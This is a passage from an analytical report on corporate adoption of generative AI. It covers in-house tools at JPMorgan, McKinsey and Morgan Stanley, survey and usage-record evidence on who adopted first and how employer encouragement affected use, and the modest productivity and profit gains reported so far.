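2. The tool searches the company's documents for passages about the contract. It searches only files that she has permission to open. Without this rule, an intern could ask about a secret takeover and get an answer from a file he could never have opened himself.
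3. A program called a gateway adds these passages to her question and sends everything to an outside model, under a contract that forbids the supplier to train on it.
4. The model writes an answer based on the passages, and the tool shows her which documents they came from so that she can check.
5. The tool records who asked, what they asked, which model answered and what it cost. Compliance staff can look into a problem later, and the finance department can see where the money goes.

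Engineers call steps 2 to 4 retrieval-augmented generation. The model doesn't need training on the company's files, because the tool gives it the relevant pages each time.

The gateway also lets a company change models without changing what staff see. Waldron's team designed LLM Suite this way because it expected different models to be good at different things. Before adding a model, the bank tests how secure it is and which tasks it suits.

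Preparing the documents is often harder than connecting the model to them. Before JPMorgan connects a new data source, it asks who is responsible for the source, whether it is authoritative, and whether it contradicts or duplicates another source. Otherwise the tool might answer a question about holiday pay from a policy that the bank replaced years ago.

Morgan Stanley, another American bank, had to improve the search itself. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* describes an assistant that helps financial advisers find information in the bank's research and documents. At first it could answer 7,000 questions, and later any question from a collection of 100,000 documents. Advisers and prompt engineers graded its summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the bank tested it daily on sample questions to catch answers that had got worse. OpenAI agreed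 not to retain any of the bank's data.

Building a tool also changes how a company pays for AI. Waldron said that the only variable cost of LLM Suite is computing, so an employee who doesn't use it costs nothing. To take invented prices, licences at $360 a year for 250,000 people would cost $90 million a year, whether or not anybody used them. If half of those people used an internal tool on 220 days a year, at 10 cents a day, the computing would cost $2.75 million. The bank would also have to pay the engineers who build and maintain the tool, but a department head would find it much easier to approve its use.

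Heavy use reverses the advantage. If each person's use cost $4 a day, an amount coding agents can easily exceed, the bill would be $110 million. A company that pays by use and tells its staff to use AI as much as possible will have to watch its spending, as JPMorgan started to do in 2026.

### Three tools and their users

McKinsey tested Lilli with 500 people, then with 5,000, before the full launch to 45,000. According to the firm, the rollout began in July 2023 and every employee had access by October. McKinsey also reports that about a year after launch, 72% of the firm was active on Lilli and staff were sending more than 500,000 prompts a month. That is about 15 prompts a month for each active person, or less than one per working day. McKinsey acknowledged that it had more work to do to get people to use Lilli regularly.

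The share of staff using Lilli then hardly changed. *McKinsey Is Using AI to Create PowerPoints* (Shibu, 2025) reported in June 2025 that more than 75% of the firm's 43,000 employees used it every month, and Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Consultants Are Letting New Technology Take Over an Essential Part* later put the share at around three-quarters. Most of Lilli's users seem to have started in its first year. The tool itself changed more, and now drafts slides from simple text prompts.

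Morgan Stanley became OpenAI's partner in March 2023 and fully rolled out its assistant six months later, according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley's Open AI-powered solution for advisors has expanded* (2024). By June 2024 the bank reported adoption by 98% of advisers, which OpenAI's account describes more exactly as 98% of adviser teams. A team may count as an adopter even if only one member uses the assistant. If teams had four members and each member had a 62% chance of using it, independently of the others, about 98% of teams would include at least one user.

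Morgan Stanley appointed a head of AI for the whole firm in March 2024, after it had introduced the assistant, according to IMD, a business school. It then added a tool that turns recorded client meetings into notes for the adviser to check, and another that helps investment bankers search its research. Celent (2026), a research firm, gave the bank an award for using AI agents in the routine work that supports advisers, such as opening accounts and moving money.

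LLM Suite grew the fastest of the three. About 50,000 JPMorgan employees, or 15% of the workforce, had access in July 2024. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war* (2024) put the number at more than 60,000 in August. JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025) reported that the bank had "onboarded" 200,000 users within eight months of the launch. According to Waldron's later interview with McKinsey, nearly 250,000 people had access and just under half of the bank's employees used generative AI tools every day.

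American Banker described the 200,000 as people using LLM Suite, but some onboarded users may have signed in once and never returned. The daily figure better measures depth of use, although it covers generative AI tools in general, and some of the bank's engineers also use ChatGPT and Claude Code.

| Tool | Opened to staff | Reported use | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McKinsey's Lilli | July to October 2023 | 72% of staff active after a year; over 75% monthly in June 2025 | Drafts slides; around three-quarters of staff use it |
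| Morgan Stanley's assistant | September 2023 | 98% of adviser teams by June 2024 | The bank has added tools for meetings, research and support work |
| JPMorgan's LLM Suite | From summer 2024, in phases | 200,000 onboarded in eight months; later, just under half of all staff used some generative AI daily | In use in 2026, alongside a new Employee Assistant |

The organisations behind these figures benefit from them. McKinsey sells its clients a version of the system behind Lilli, and OpenAI published the Morgan Stanley story to attract business customers. JPMorgan's numbers come from its own staff and from an award announcement. Companies have little reason to write about chatbots that nobody used, so the public accounts would look much the same even if most internal tools had failed.

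Even at JPMorgan, the number of projects is a poor measure of results. Dimon told investors in July 2026 that the bank had around 1,000 AI uses under development, of which about 50 were its largest efforts, according to PYMNTS. Two months later, the French trade publication LeMagIT (2026) reported about 1,000 uses already deployed, with 5% having a significant impact. In both accounts, about 5% of the uses matter most, but the accounts differ on whether the thousand are in use.

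### From building to buying

By 2026, banks could buy much of what they had built for themselves in 2023 and 2024. That September, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large financial firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). Staff sign in through their employer's system, and administrators decide what each role can use and how long the product keeps data. A bank can connect its subscriptions to financial data from Bloomberg or FactSet and load its own presentation templates. Anthropic had offered a version of Claude for financial analysis since July 2025.

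OpenAI designed the product with Morgan Stanley and the investment bank Evercore. Morgan Stanley, which began with its own assistant, therefore helped make a product that its rivals can buy. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, hopes it will be the only AI product a large bank needs.

A launch doesn't show that banks are switching. The a16z finding that ready-made products were overtaking custom ones is broader evidence, but a16z owns stakes in start-ups that sell such products, and Fortune's report on agents built in-house at Fortune 500 companies suggests the opposite. Both can be true if companies buy the chat assistant and build their own agents on a supplier's platform.

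JPMorgan buys coding tools for its engineers and also builds AI tools in-house. In 2026, JPMorganChase's *Investor Reports* still described LLM Suite as "homegrown" and announced the Employee Assistant, a new AI agent for staff. JPMorgan designed its gateway to keep the freedom to change models, which a company loses if it switches entirely to one supplier's product.

Companies' next choices may show why they built their own tools. Those that built them because they couldn't buy anything secure are likely to switch now that they can. Those that were trying to get ahead of their rivals are likely to keep building, because rivals can buy ChatGPT too. New projects are a clearer test than existing ones, since companies may also keep old tools because they are reluctant to abandon the work.

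Internal tools may also have put pressure on other companies. JPMorganChase says, citing American Banker, that the attention LLM Suite received inspired competitors to launch similar products. Alex Jimenez of Backbase, which sells software to banks, told American Banker that the rollout probably pushed other banks to speed up. This would be the strategic complementarity that the economists model, but the evidence is one consultant's opinion and a blog post about an award. Other banks may also have launched tools to replace their own bans.

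### Whether internal tools sped up adoption

The number of people using a new internal tool starts at zero, even if many employees already use a public chatbot. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees use personal ChatGPT accounts without permission. The company launches its own tool, 50 people start using it, and the company reports growth from 0 to 50. But if all 30 switched to the new tool, the launch added only 20 AI users and made the other 30 employees' use safer.

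JPMorgan says that employee demand helped drive the growth of LLM Suite, which implies that many of its staff wanted such a tool before they had one. Some of them had probably used a chatbot at home or on their phones, but the bank's figures can't show how many.

JPMorgan's usage figures suggest that the tool did more than replace hidden use. Just under half of the bank's employees used generative AI every day by around late 2025, against 12% of American workers in the November 2025 survey described earlier. The comparison isn't fair, because bank staff do more work that suits language models than the average worker does, but the type of work alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Free access for nearly everyone, training and a connection to the bank's own data probably contributed.

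The effect should also depend on what the tool does. A chat window that drafts emails mostly replaces something staff could already get elsewhere. Morgan Stanley's assistant let advisers get answers from 100,000 of the bank's documents, which they had no other way to do, even with a personal chatbot account.

At companies that had banned chatbots, some of the apparent speed also came from employees catching up after the ban. JPMorgan brought 200,000 people onto LLM Suite in eight months, which is very quick for a bank. But it reached that number more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and it had restricted ChatGPT for much of that time. Comparing its staff with those of a similar bank that never restricted ChatGPT would show how much of the growth the internal tool caused and how much was adoption that the ban had delayed.

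## Which companies and workers used it first

JPMorgan's usage figures begin on the day the bank launched its own tool, so they exclude any earlier use by its staff. Finding out who used generative AI first takes evidence from many employers. Suppliers' records show which companies signed a contract and how heavily their staff then used the product. Surveys of workers also cover tools that people used without a contract.

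### What OpenAI's customer records show

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of organisations that signed up between January 2024 and March 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that an employer buys and administers centrally. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI, which paid the other two, who teach at Columbia and Wharton, as contractors. OpenAI gains if its product looks popular, and nobody outside the company can check the figures. But the records are automatic, so unlike the executive surveys, they don't rely on what executives say about their own companies.

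The organisations' total output, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output from those that had signed up by June 2025 grew roughly fourfold, so they accounted for about half of the growth (3 of the 6 units added for every unit produced in June 2025). Tokens may overstate the growth in use, though, if newer models write longer answers.

Use also sped up in early 2026 among all customers at once, whether they had signed up in 2024 or a few months before. If the only cause had been staff getting used to the tool, use would have sped up at different times, depending on when each employer bought it. Better models are a likely cause, because OpenAI can release one to all its customers at about the same time. Executives everywhere also saw software shares fall that February, but frightened executives would probably need longer to change what thousands of employees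 do each day. Coding agents explain little of this growth, since most of it came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Which public companies signed up

The researchers also compared American public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise with those that hadn't.

| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Revenue | $2.3 billion | $210 million |
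| Market value | $5.0 billion | $316 million |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than other companies to adopt generative AI. This gap is very large given that adopters made up only about 3% of the companies in the data. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers included only a random sample of adopters to avoid revealing how much business OpenAI does. When they ranked companies against others in the same industry and year, the gap was 11.3 points, so it doesn't arise only because big companies cluster in industries that suit AI.

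Some of the difference in size may come from how the comparison works. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT Business, and the researchers left out companies that had bought this or another OpenAI product but not ChatGPT Enterprise. If those were mostly smaller firms, leaving them out makes OpenAI's customers look larger than they are. The companies counted as "non-adopters" may also include heavy users of Claude or Microsoft's Copilot.

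Adopters had also invested more before ChatGPT existed. Chatterji and colleagues added up each company's past spending on research and on selling, general and administrative costs, which economists use as a rough measure of investment in how a company is organised. Companies with more of either per employee in 2021 were more likely to adopt later. Outside technology and other research-heavy industries, the link with administrative spending halved and could have been due to chance. The researchers think companies that had invested more were better prepared to find uses for the tool and fit it into their work. But administrative spending also pays for many office staff, and chatbots are best at office work, so the same result would appear if companies had bought the tool where it was most useful.

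Adopters had higher revenue per employee than similar non-adopters, and the heaviest users among them also tended to have a higher market value per employee. This strength makes fear of failure a less obvious motive but doesn't rule it out, because a strong company can face a dangerous rival, and a failing one may have no money for new software. The link with company size is also consistent with executives worrying about their careers, since BCG found more urgency about AI among chief executives of the largest companies. The records are good evidence that larger, more capable companies tended to adopt earlier, but they don't include companies' reasons for adopting.

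Larger adopters used the product less per employee, with fewer messages, fewer weekly users and less output. For example, if 300 of a software firm's 500 employees and 10,000 of an insurer's 50,000 used ChatGPT Enterprise every week, the insurer would be a much bigger customer, but only 20% of its staff would use the tool, compared with 60% at the software firm. Such light use fits Gilbert's account of threatened companies, but it also fits a cautious trial or a workforce whose jobs don't involve much writing.

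### Who used it inside those companies

Chatterji and colleagues matched some users to job titles at 1,764 organisations six months after adoption. At the average organisation, executives, founders and partners made up about 9% of weekly users but sent fewer messages than other users there. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user.

The researchers didn't know how many executives each organisation employed, so they couldn't tell whether executives were more likely than other employees to use the tool. The low message count matches the light use that executives reported in the four-country survey. It is weak evidence about who pushed for adoption, since a chief executive can sign the contract and leave the use of the tool to other employees.

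People in every major industry mostly used generative AI for similar tasks. More than half of weekly users wrote documents or technical text with it, and nearly half did technical digital work. Their messages to the AI were concentrated in those two activities and in drafting messages to other people. The better-models explanation predicts this clustering in a few tasks that models do well.

### Skills that companies already had

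Big companies with large research budgets differ from other companies in too many ways for a comparison to show that capability caused adoption. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) uses the pandemic as a cleaner test. If adopting one technology leaves a company with skills and systems that make the next one easier to adopt, companies that hired more remote workers in 2021 and 2022 should have adopted generative AI faster.

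Managers who like new technology probably took to both remote work and generative AI, so simply comparing companies would prove little. Schubert instead estimated how much remote hiring pressure from other employers caused. Suppose two similar accounting firms hire in different cities, and the other employers competing for accountants can easily offer remote work in only one of them. The firm in that city has to offer more remote jobs to attract staff, whether or not its managers like technology. Schubert then checked whether companies under more of this pressure went on to mention generative AI in more of their job adverts.

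Schubert found that a 10-percentage-point increase in remote hiring raised the share of job adverts mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 percentage points. The effect was 0.7 points in comparisons of occupations within the same company. Companies with more remote work had also hired more people with technical and managerial skills. On calls with investors, executives linked remote work to spending on cloud access, data systems and security, and later mentioned the same things when discussing generative AI.

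The results would be misleading if cities with many remote-friendly employers also had more people who knew AI, but the results within companies held when Schubert allowed for differences between metropolitan areas. A bigger limitation is that the study uses job adverts, which don't show when a company just gives its existing staff a chatbot, and follows them only to September 2024. Still, this is the best evidence that some companies moved faster for a reason unrelated to their leaders' fear of AI.

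The effect was larger at companies that ordered staff back to the office. Schubert interprets this to mean that remote work had gone badly there, so these companies had more to gain from automating. Another possibility is that executives who order staff back to the office also tend to order them to use AI.

### Following competitors' hiring

Companies may also build up AI skills because their competitors do. In *Herding Toward AI*, a short conference paper on early results, Godoy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used employees' online profiles to measure how closely companies followed their peers in acquiring AI talent. Companies that followed their peers and were also good at absorbing outside knowledge attracted about $630,000 more in capital investment.

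If investors reward companies for following others, managers have a reason to follow even when they doubt that AI will be profitable. But $630,000 is very little money for a Fortune 500 company. The reward also depended on a company's ability to use what it had copied, so investors may have been rewarding competence more than conformity.

Similar hiring doesn't prove copying either, because companies in one industry may need the same skills at the same time. Such hiring would be spurious herding.

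### Whether employees started first

Supplier records begin only when the employer signs, so surveys of workers are the only good evidence on shadow AI.

Many employees appear to have started using generative AI before their employers adopted it. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) found that half of Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to the chatbot, such as software developers, journalists and office clerks, had already used it. The survey took place in late 2023, when many employers were still restricting ChatGPT, so orders from executives are unlikely to have caused most of this early use.

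The same was true of many German employees a year later. For *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in the second half of 2024, independently of their employers. About 64% used some kind of AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced the tool they relied on most. ZEW concluded in *Employees Use AI*, a press release about research for the German labour ministry, that firms were lagging behind what their employees wanted.

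The other two-thirds weren't all using shadow AI. Some may have had their manager's approval to choose their own tools, or worked somewhere with no rule about it, so two-thirds is an upper limit on the share of users whose main tool was shadow AI. The survey counted every kind of AI, including image recognition and collaborative robots, but text tools were by far the most common.

Poor company AI seems to affect employees' use of unapproved tools in more than one way. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 340 full-time employees online for *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*. Those whose employers supplied inadequate AI were more frustrated with it but less afraid of missing out, and the two feelings had different effects on unapproved use.

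People probably feel less pressure to keep up when their whole company is behind. If so, some of the fear comes after adoption, as it did among the JPMorgan staff waiting for LLM Suite. But the survey is small, and answers collected at one time can't show which came first.

### Where companies use AI, workers use it too

By 2024, companies' use of AI and workers' use were closely linked in Europe. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. Henseke grouped the workers by country and industry, then compared the share of each group who used generative AI with companies' AI use in a separate official survey. Across 303 groups, the correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

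A correlation that high has at least three possible explanations. Companies may have bought AI and had their staff use it. Staff may have started using it first, and companies may have bought licences to catch up. Or companies and staff may both have taken up AI in the industries that already had the right computers and skills. Henseke's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The strongest predictor of use was whether the job suited generative AI. In the least suitable fifth of occupations, 1.5% of workers used it, against almost a quarter in the most suitable fifth. Among employees in suitable occupations, those with a degree, more analytical work or more influence over how their workplace was run were especially likely to use it. Henseke measured that influence by asking, for example, whether managers consulted employees before setting objectives. If employees had used AI mainly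 because they were ordered to, those with little influence would probably have used it about as much as anyone else. But most companies hadn't issued such orders by early 2024, so this is evidence mainly about how use began.

Company size seems to matter more for what companies buy than for what workers do. After adjusting for skills, tasks and influence, Henseke found that having a job suited to generative AI was linked to using it about as strongly at small workplaces as at large ones. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of US workers at sites with more than 250 employees used generative AI, against 26% at sites with fewer than ten, but those figures don't adjust for differences in the jobs people do. In Denmark, larger firms were no more likely than smaller ones to encourage staff to use chatbots, but they were more likely to buy a business version.

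### How much encouragement adds

Workers were more likely to use chatbots when their employers encouraged it. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024 and compared people of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation. Where employers didn't encourage the use of chatbots, 47% of workers had used one for work. Where employers did, 83% had. Daily use was 8% without encouragement and 21% with it.

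*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the revised version of the study, separates encouragement from other employer actions. The earlier baseline of 47% included workplaces that supplied a chatbot or training without encouraging anyone to use it. Excluding those workplaces lowers the baseline to 41%.

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily | Daily users as a share of all users |
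| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 41% | 7% | 17% |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% | 24% |
| Encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained staff | 93% | 28% | 30% |

When employers supplied a chatbot without encouraging its use, 57% of workers used chatbots, and when they offered only training, 69% did. Encouraging workers to use AI, which costs almost nothing, was associated with more use than buying them a tool. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that because chatbots are so cheap, how the organisation supports their use matters more.

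Bick and colleagues found something similar in surveys of workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and 2026. Encouragement and the supply of tools both predicted whether people used generative AI, but training didn't. American workers were on average 10.9 percentage points more likely than Europeans to use generative AI. Differences in the kinds of jobs, companies and workers accounted for 6.1 of those points, and differences in encouragement accounted for nearly all of the rest.

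"Accounted for" here doesn't necessarily mean "caused". Suppose, with invented figures, that AI use is 30 percentage points higher among workers whose employers encourage it, and that the share of workers encouraged is 15 points higher in the United States than in Europe. Encouragement then accounts for 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points of the gap in use, even if American employers encouraged AI only because their staff were already using it.

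### Why encouragement can deepen use that employees began

Employees started using generative AI before their employers adopted it, but employers still made a large difference, mostly to how much employees used it. For example, a claims handler with a private ChatGPT account can ask it to polish an email after taking out the names, but she can't paste in a customer's file, ask a colleague for a better prompt or admit that a report took her one hour instead of three. Once her employer approves, she can do all three, and with a company chatbot she can also search the firm's own documents.

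The Danish figures suggest that encouragement probably also led some existing chatbot users to use them more. With encouragement alone, 76 of every 100 workers have tried a chatbot and 18 use one daily, compared with 41 and 7 of every 100 similar workers without it. If encouragement had no effect on the 41 who would have started anyway, all 11 extra daily users would be among the 35 newcomers. Then 31% of the newcomers would be daily users, against 17% of the people who started by themselves. That is unlikely, since the keenest people usually start first, unless many keen workers had been waiting for permission.

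Employer involvement was also associated with more frequent use in Germany. Among people whose main AI tool came from their employer, 45% used AI often or always, compared with 23% of those who had found their own. The gap was smaller for text tools alone (27% compared with 18%), which employees can easily get for themselves.

The two studies disagree about whether employers also bring in new users. Arntz and colleagues conclude that employers' tools lead existing users to use AI more intensively but don't add new users. But they asked only AI users where their tools came from, so they couldn't tell how many non-users had access to an employer's tool. The Danish survey is better evidence on this point, and it found many more users where employers encouraged AI use. The gap in use between men and women also shrank with encouragement, from about 12 points to 5, which suggests that some of the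 new users had been waiting for approval.

None of this proves that encouragement caused the extra use. Managers may encourage AI because their staff are already enthusiastic, and enthusiastic people may choose employers who allow it. A worker who uses a chatbot every day is also more likely to notice and remember that the employer encourages it. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this last problem by using coworkers' answers about the employer's policy, and the results held. They still call their estimates descriptive.

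### What lay behind the encouragement

When employers encourage workers to use generative AI, the encouragement may come from a head of department who likes the tool, or from a wish to curb unapproved use, rather than from a frightened chief executive's order. In Denmark, the employers that encouraged it were somewhat younger, more productive and more likely to be privately owned.

Pressure may also act on employees more than on executives. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer tied rewards and promotion to individual performance and dealt with poor performance. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use generative AI. People whose pay depends on their output have a reason to look for ways to increase that output, whatever their chief executive believes about the company's survival. These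 employers were also more likely to encourage AI use and supply tools, so the effect of incentives is hard to separate from the effect of that support.

In Denmark, similar firms differed widely in whether they encouraged workers in the same occupation to use generative AI. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations. If competition had forced employers to act, similar firms should have behaved more alike. Some of the variation probably comes from workers misreporting their employer's policy, and the rest may reflect individual managers' hopes or fears. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers, not managers, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

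## What the spending changed

The results of buying AI may show managers' motives better than anything they said beforehand. Companies whose leaders bought it out of fear should have spent a lot and changed little about how people work, while those whose leaders bought it because they had seen it pay off should have returns to report.

### What executives report

In the four-country survey, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their firm's employment and sales per employee over the past three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI. Even if every firm that reported an effect on sales per employee was a user, about five in six users reported none.

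To calculate an average, the researchers counted every gain below 5% as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%. By this rough method, AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% in three years. The same executives expected AI to raise it by 1.4% over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives expected the largest gain, 2.3%. But 60% of firms expected no effect on productivity.

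Executives have overestimated AI's near-term effects before, at least on jobs. In McKinsey's yearly survey for 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In the latest edition, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 14% said it had done so, and 39% expected it to do so in the year ahead. The executives in the four-country survey have a good record of forecasting their own sales, but they have had much more practice at that than at forecasting AI's effects.

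### Why American finance chiefs saw larger gains

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 senior financial executives in the United States, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, they thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, about six times the gain the four-country survey found over three years.

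Most of the gap comes from different definitions of productivity. If an accounts team closes the monthly books in four days instead of six, its finance chief can truthfully report higher output per worker, even if the company has sold nothing more. Baslandze and colleagues therefore also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. By that measure, the productivity gain from AI in 2025 was 0.6%.

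| | Four-country survey | Finance chiefs, output per worker | Finance chiefs, revenue per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain so far | 0.29% in three years | 1.8% in 2025 | 0.6% in 2025 |
| Firms with no gain | At least 89% | At least half | At least three-quarters |
| Expected gain | 1.4% over the next three years | 3.0% in 2026 | 1.8% in 2026 |

The surveys look more alike when one counts the firms that gained nothing, since a few firms with large gains raise the finance chiefs' averages. A smaller difference remains, because 0.6% in one year is more than 0.29% in three. The questions may explain it, since an executive who sees no effect on productivity in general might still tick "1 to 5%" when asked only about revenue, and the researchers count that answer as 3%. The mix of firms probably doesn't explain it, because the 0.6% didn't change when the researchers reweighted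 their sample to match the American economy.

Revenue per worker rose by about 0.8% in finance and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and lower-skilled services. Firms reported larger revenue gains if they had invested in AI to improve their products or reach customers, but not if they had invested to cut labour costs. Cutting labour costs was one of the weaker motives, scoring 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.9 for more efficient production. The list of motives didn't include pressure from competitors or the board, so these answers can't show how much it mattered.

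Most of these firms had spent too little on AI to expect much from it. The median firm spent $2,000 in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026. A firm with the sample's median revenue of $46 million would be spending less than 0.1% of its sales on AI, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that its survival is at stake. Even among firms with at least 500 employees, the median planned spending was only $300,000. A few very large budgets raised the average for 2025 to $5.8 million. If fear led to heavy spending, it was probably at those few firms.

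Among the firms that invested in 2025, those that spent more did not report clearly larger gains than those that spent less. The firms expected higher spending to bring larger gains in 2026.

### Who saw an effect on profits

McKinsey found that 37% of survey respondents attributed some of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, however little. This is the best-known figure on AI and profits, and people often misread it as the share of companies that have profited. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among those who used AI in their own jobs, more than a quarter were middle managers or staff without managerial duties, and many of them can't have known much about their employer's profits.

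The share of respondents whose organisation was scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share reporting an effect on profits hardly changed. Even so, 80% of individuals said AI had made them more productive.

Only 6% of respondents, 92 people, attributed at least 5% of profits to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429. Tinkoff and colleagues recommend redesign partly on this evidence, though McKinsey also sells help with it. Redesign may well help, but only about 16% of respondents whose organisations had redesigned their workflows reported this level of success so far, compared with about 2% of those whose organisations hadn't. Some of the successful organisations may also have redesigned their work because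 AI was already increasing their profits.

### Results from company records

Records of companies' activity avoid some of the problems with opinions. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million pieces of software work, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. With coding agents, the obstacle was review, when a colleague checks new code before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

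Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. If agents double the number written to 20, the team can release only 12, a gain of 20% instead of 100%, and eight unchecked changes pile up every week. If agents also make each review slower, the gain shrinks further. This is strong evidence that a company can get little from a tool that works well, and it comes from the kind of work that suits the models best.

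Danish payroll records show effects on employment that executives seem to miss. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with their own earlier trends. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms that hadn't adopted AI. The adopters had hired less, mostly in occupations exposed to AI, and executives may not think of a person never hired as an effect of AI. But the whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Larger Danish adopters, which are closer to the companies usually discussed, had changed their employment no more than other firms.

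The largest sales gains also come from small firms. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%. These sellers had few routines to change, and the platform had already chosen the models and connected the data, which an established company has to do itself.

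Comparisons of larger groups of firms also tend to link AI with higher productivity. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that labour productivity in Europe was higher where more firms used AI. The link was clearest for image recognition and process automation, so the finding is weak evidence about chatbots. A Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 European and American firms suggests that AI raises revenue per employee, according to a report by the consultancy Cebr (2026) for the bank HSBC.

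AI's effect on American productivity growth has been small so far, according to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. In November, Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" outside the technology industry. Slok based this on flat revenue per worker and profit margins at the S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. Those figures rule out a large and widespread gain in profits, but they don't show what margins would have been if the companies had not adopted AI.

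Slok also wrote that companies outside technology were pulling back. That is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's readings, which rose through the autumn, or with McKinsey's survey, in which 60% of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year.

### "Politics projects"

At a Fortune event in October 2026, four executives discussed why so many companies had seen so few results from AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Close to zero'*, reports that Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said the number of large enterprises that had truly rebuilt themselves around AI was "basically close to zero". The headline attributes this view to all four executives, but the quotation is Warner's. Greg Ulrich of Mastercard thought his company was very advanced in redesigning how it develops products.

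Until recently Warner saw remaking a company around AI as a technology project, but he now calls such efforts "politics projects". He still considers building an AI system a technology project. He seems to use "politics" for everything after that, such as persuading a department to give up staff or a step in a process that it controls. Matthieu Caillat of the insurer AXA described the work as bringing people along. Ulrich said Mastercard relied on the chief executive's sponsorship, with weekly updates for the executives who report to the chief executive, and that nobody had solved the politics of large organisations. So a company's leaders can buy the tools, and even keep senior managers' attention on them, without settling which departments will give up staff or control.

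Ulrich also gave the example of an 80-step process in which each step takes a day. If AI does one step instantly, the process takes 79 days, a saving of just over 1%. If the next step can't keep up, the work waits in a queue and no time is saved, as happened in code review. Warner's explanation is that most companies have used AI for peripheral work, such as meeting notes and marketing, because their core processes are too risky to disturb. Gilbert's threatened newspapers made a similar choice when they paid for websites and filled them with stories from their print editions.

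Accenture sponsored the event and sells the kind of help a "politics project" requires, so Warner had an interest in this diagnosis. His estimate is also unflattering to Accenture, whose clients include many of these companies. Anthropic would rather report that customers change quickly, but according to Peck, it named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth in its filing to sell shares to the public.

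### Delay, race or waste

Returns may be low because companies are still reorganising, losing the gains to competition, or wasting the money, among other possible reasons.

The argument that AI's productivity gains are delayed rests on the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 claims handlers at an insurer settle 100 claims a day. The insurer takes five of them off claims for a year to redesign the process around AI. The others settle 95 claims a day, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The company's accounts record the five salaries but not the value of the new process. Once the redesign is in use, the same 100 people settle 115 claims a day. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. The World Bank's *Making AI work* discusses whether AI is following such a curve.

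Electricity is a good precedent, since it took decades to transform factories. Warner pointed out that early factories used it only for lighting, before their owners redesigned production around electric motors. The finance chiefs also expect a delay, though a much shorter one. In all four broad sectors that Baslandze and colleagues compared, the output gain they reported for 2025 was about equal to the gain in revenue per worker they expected for 2026.

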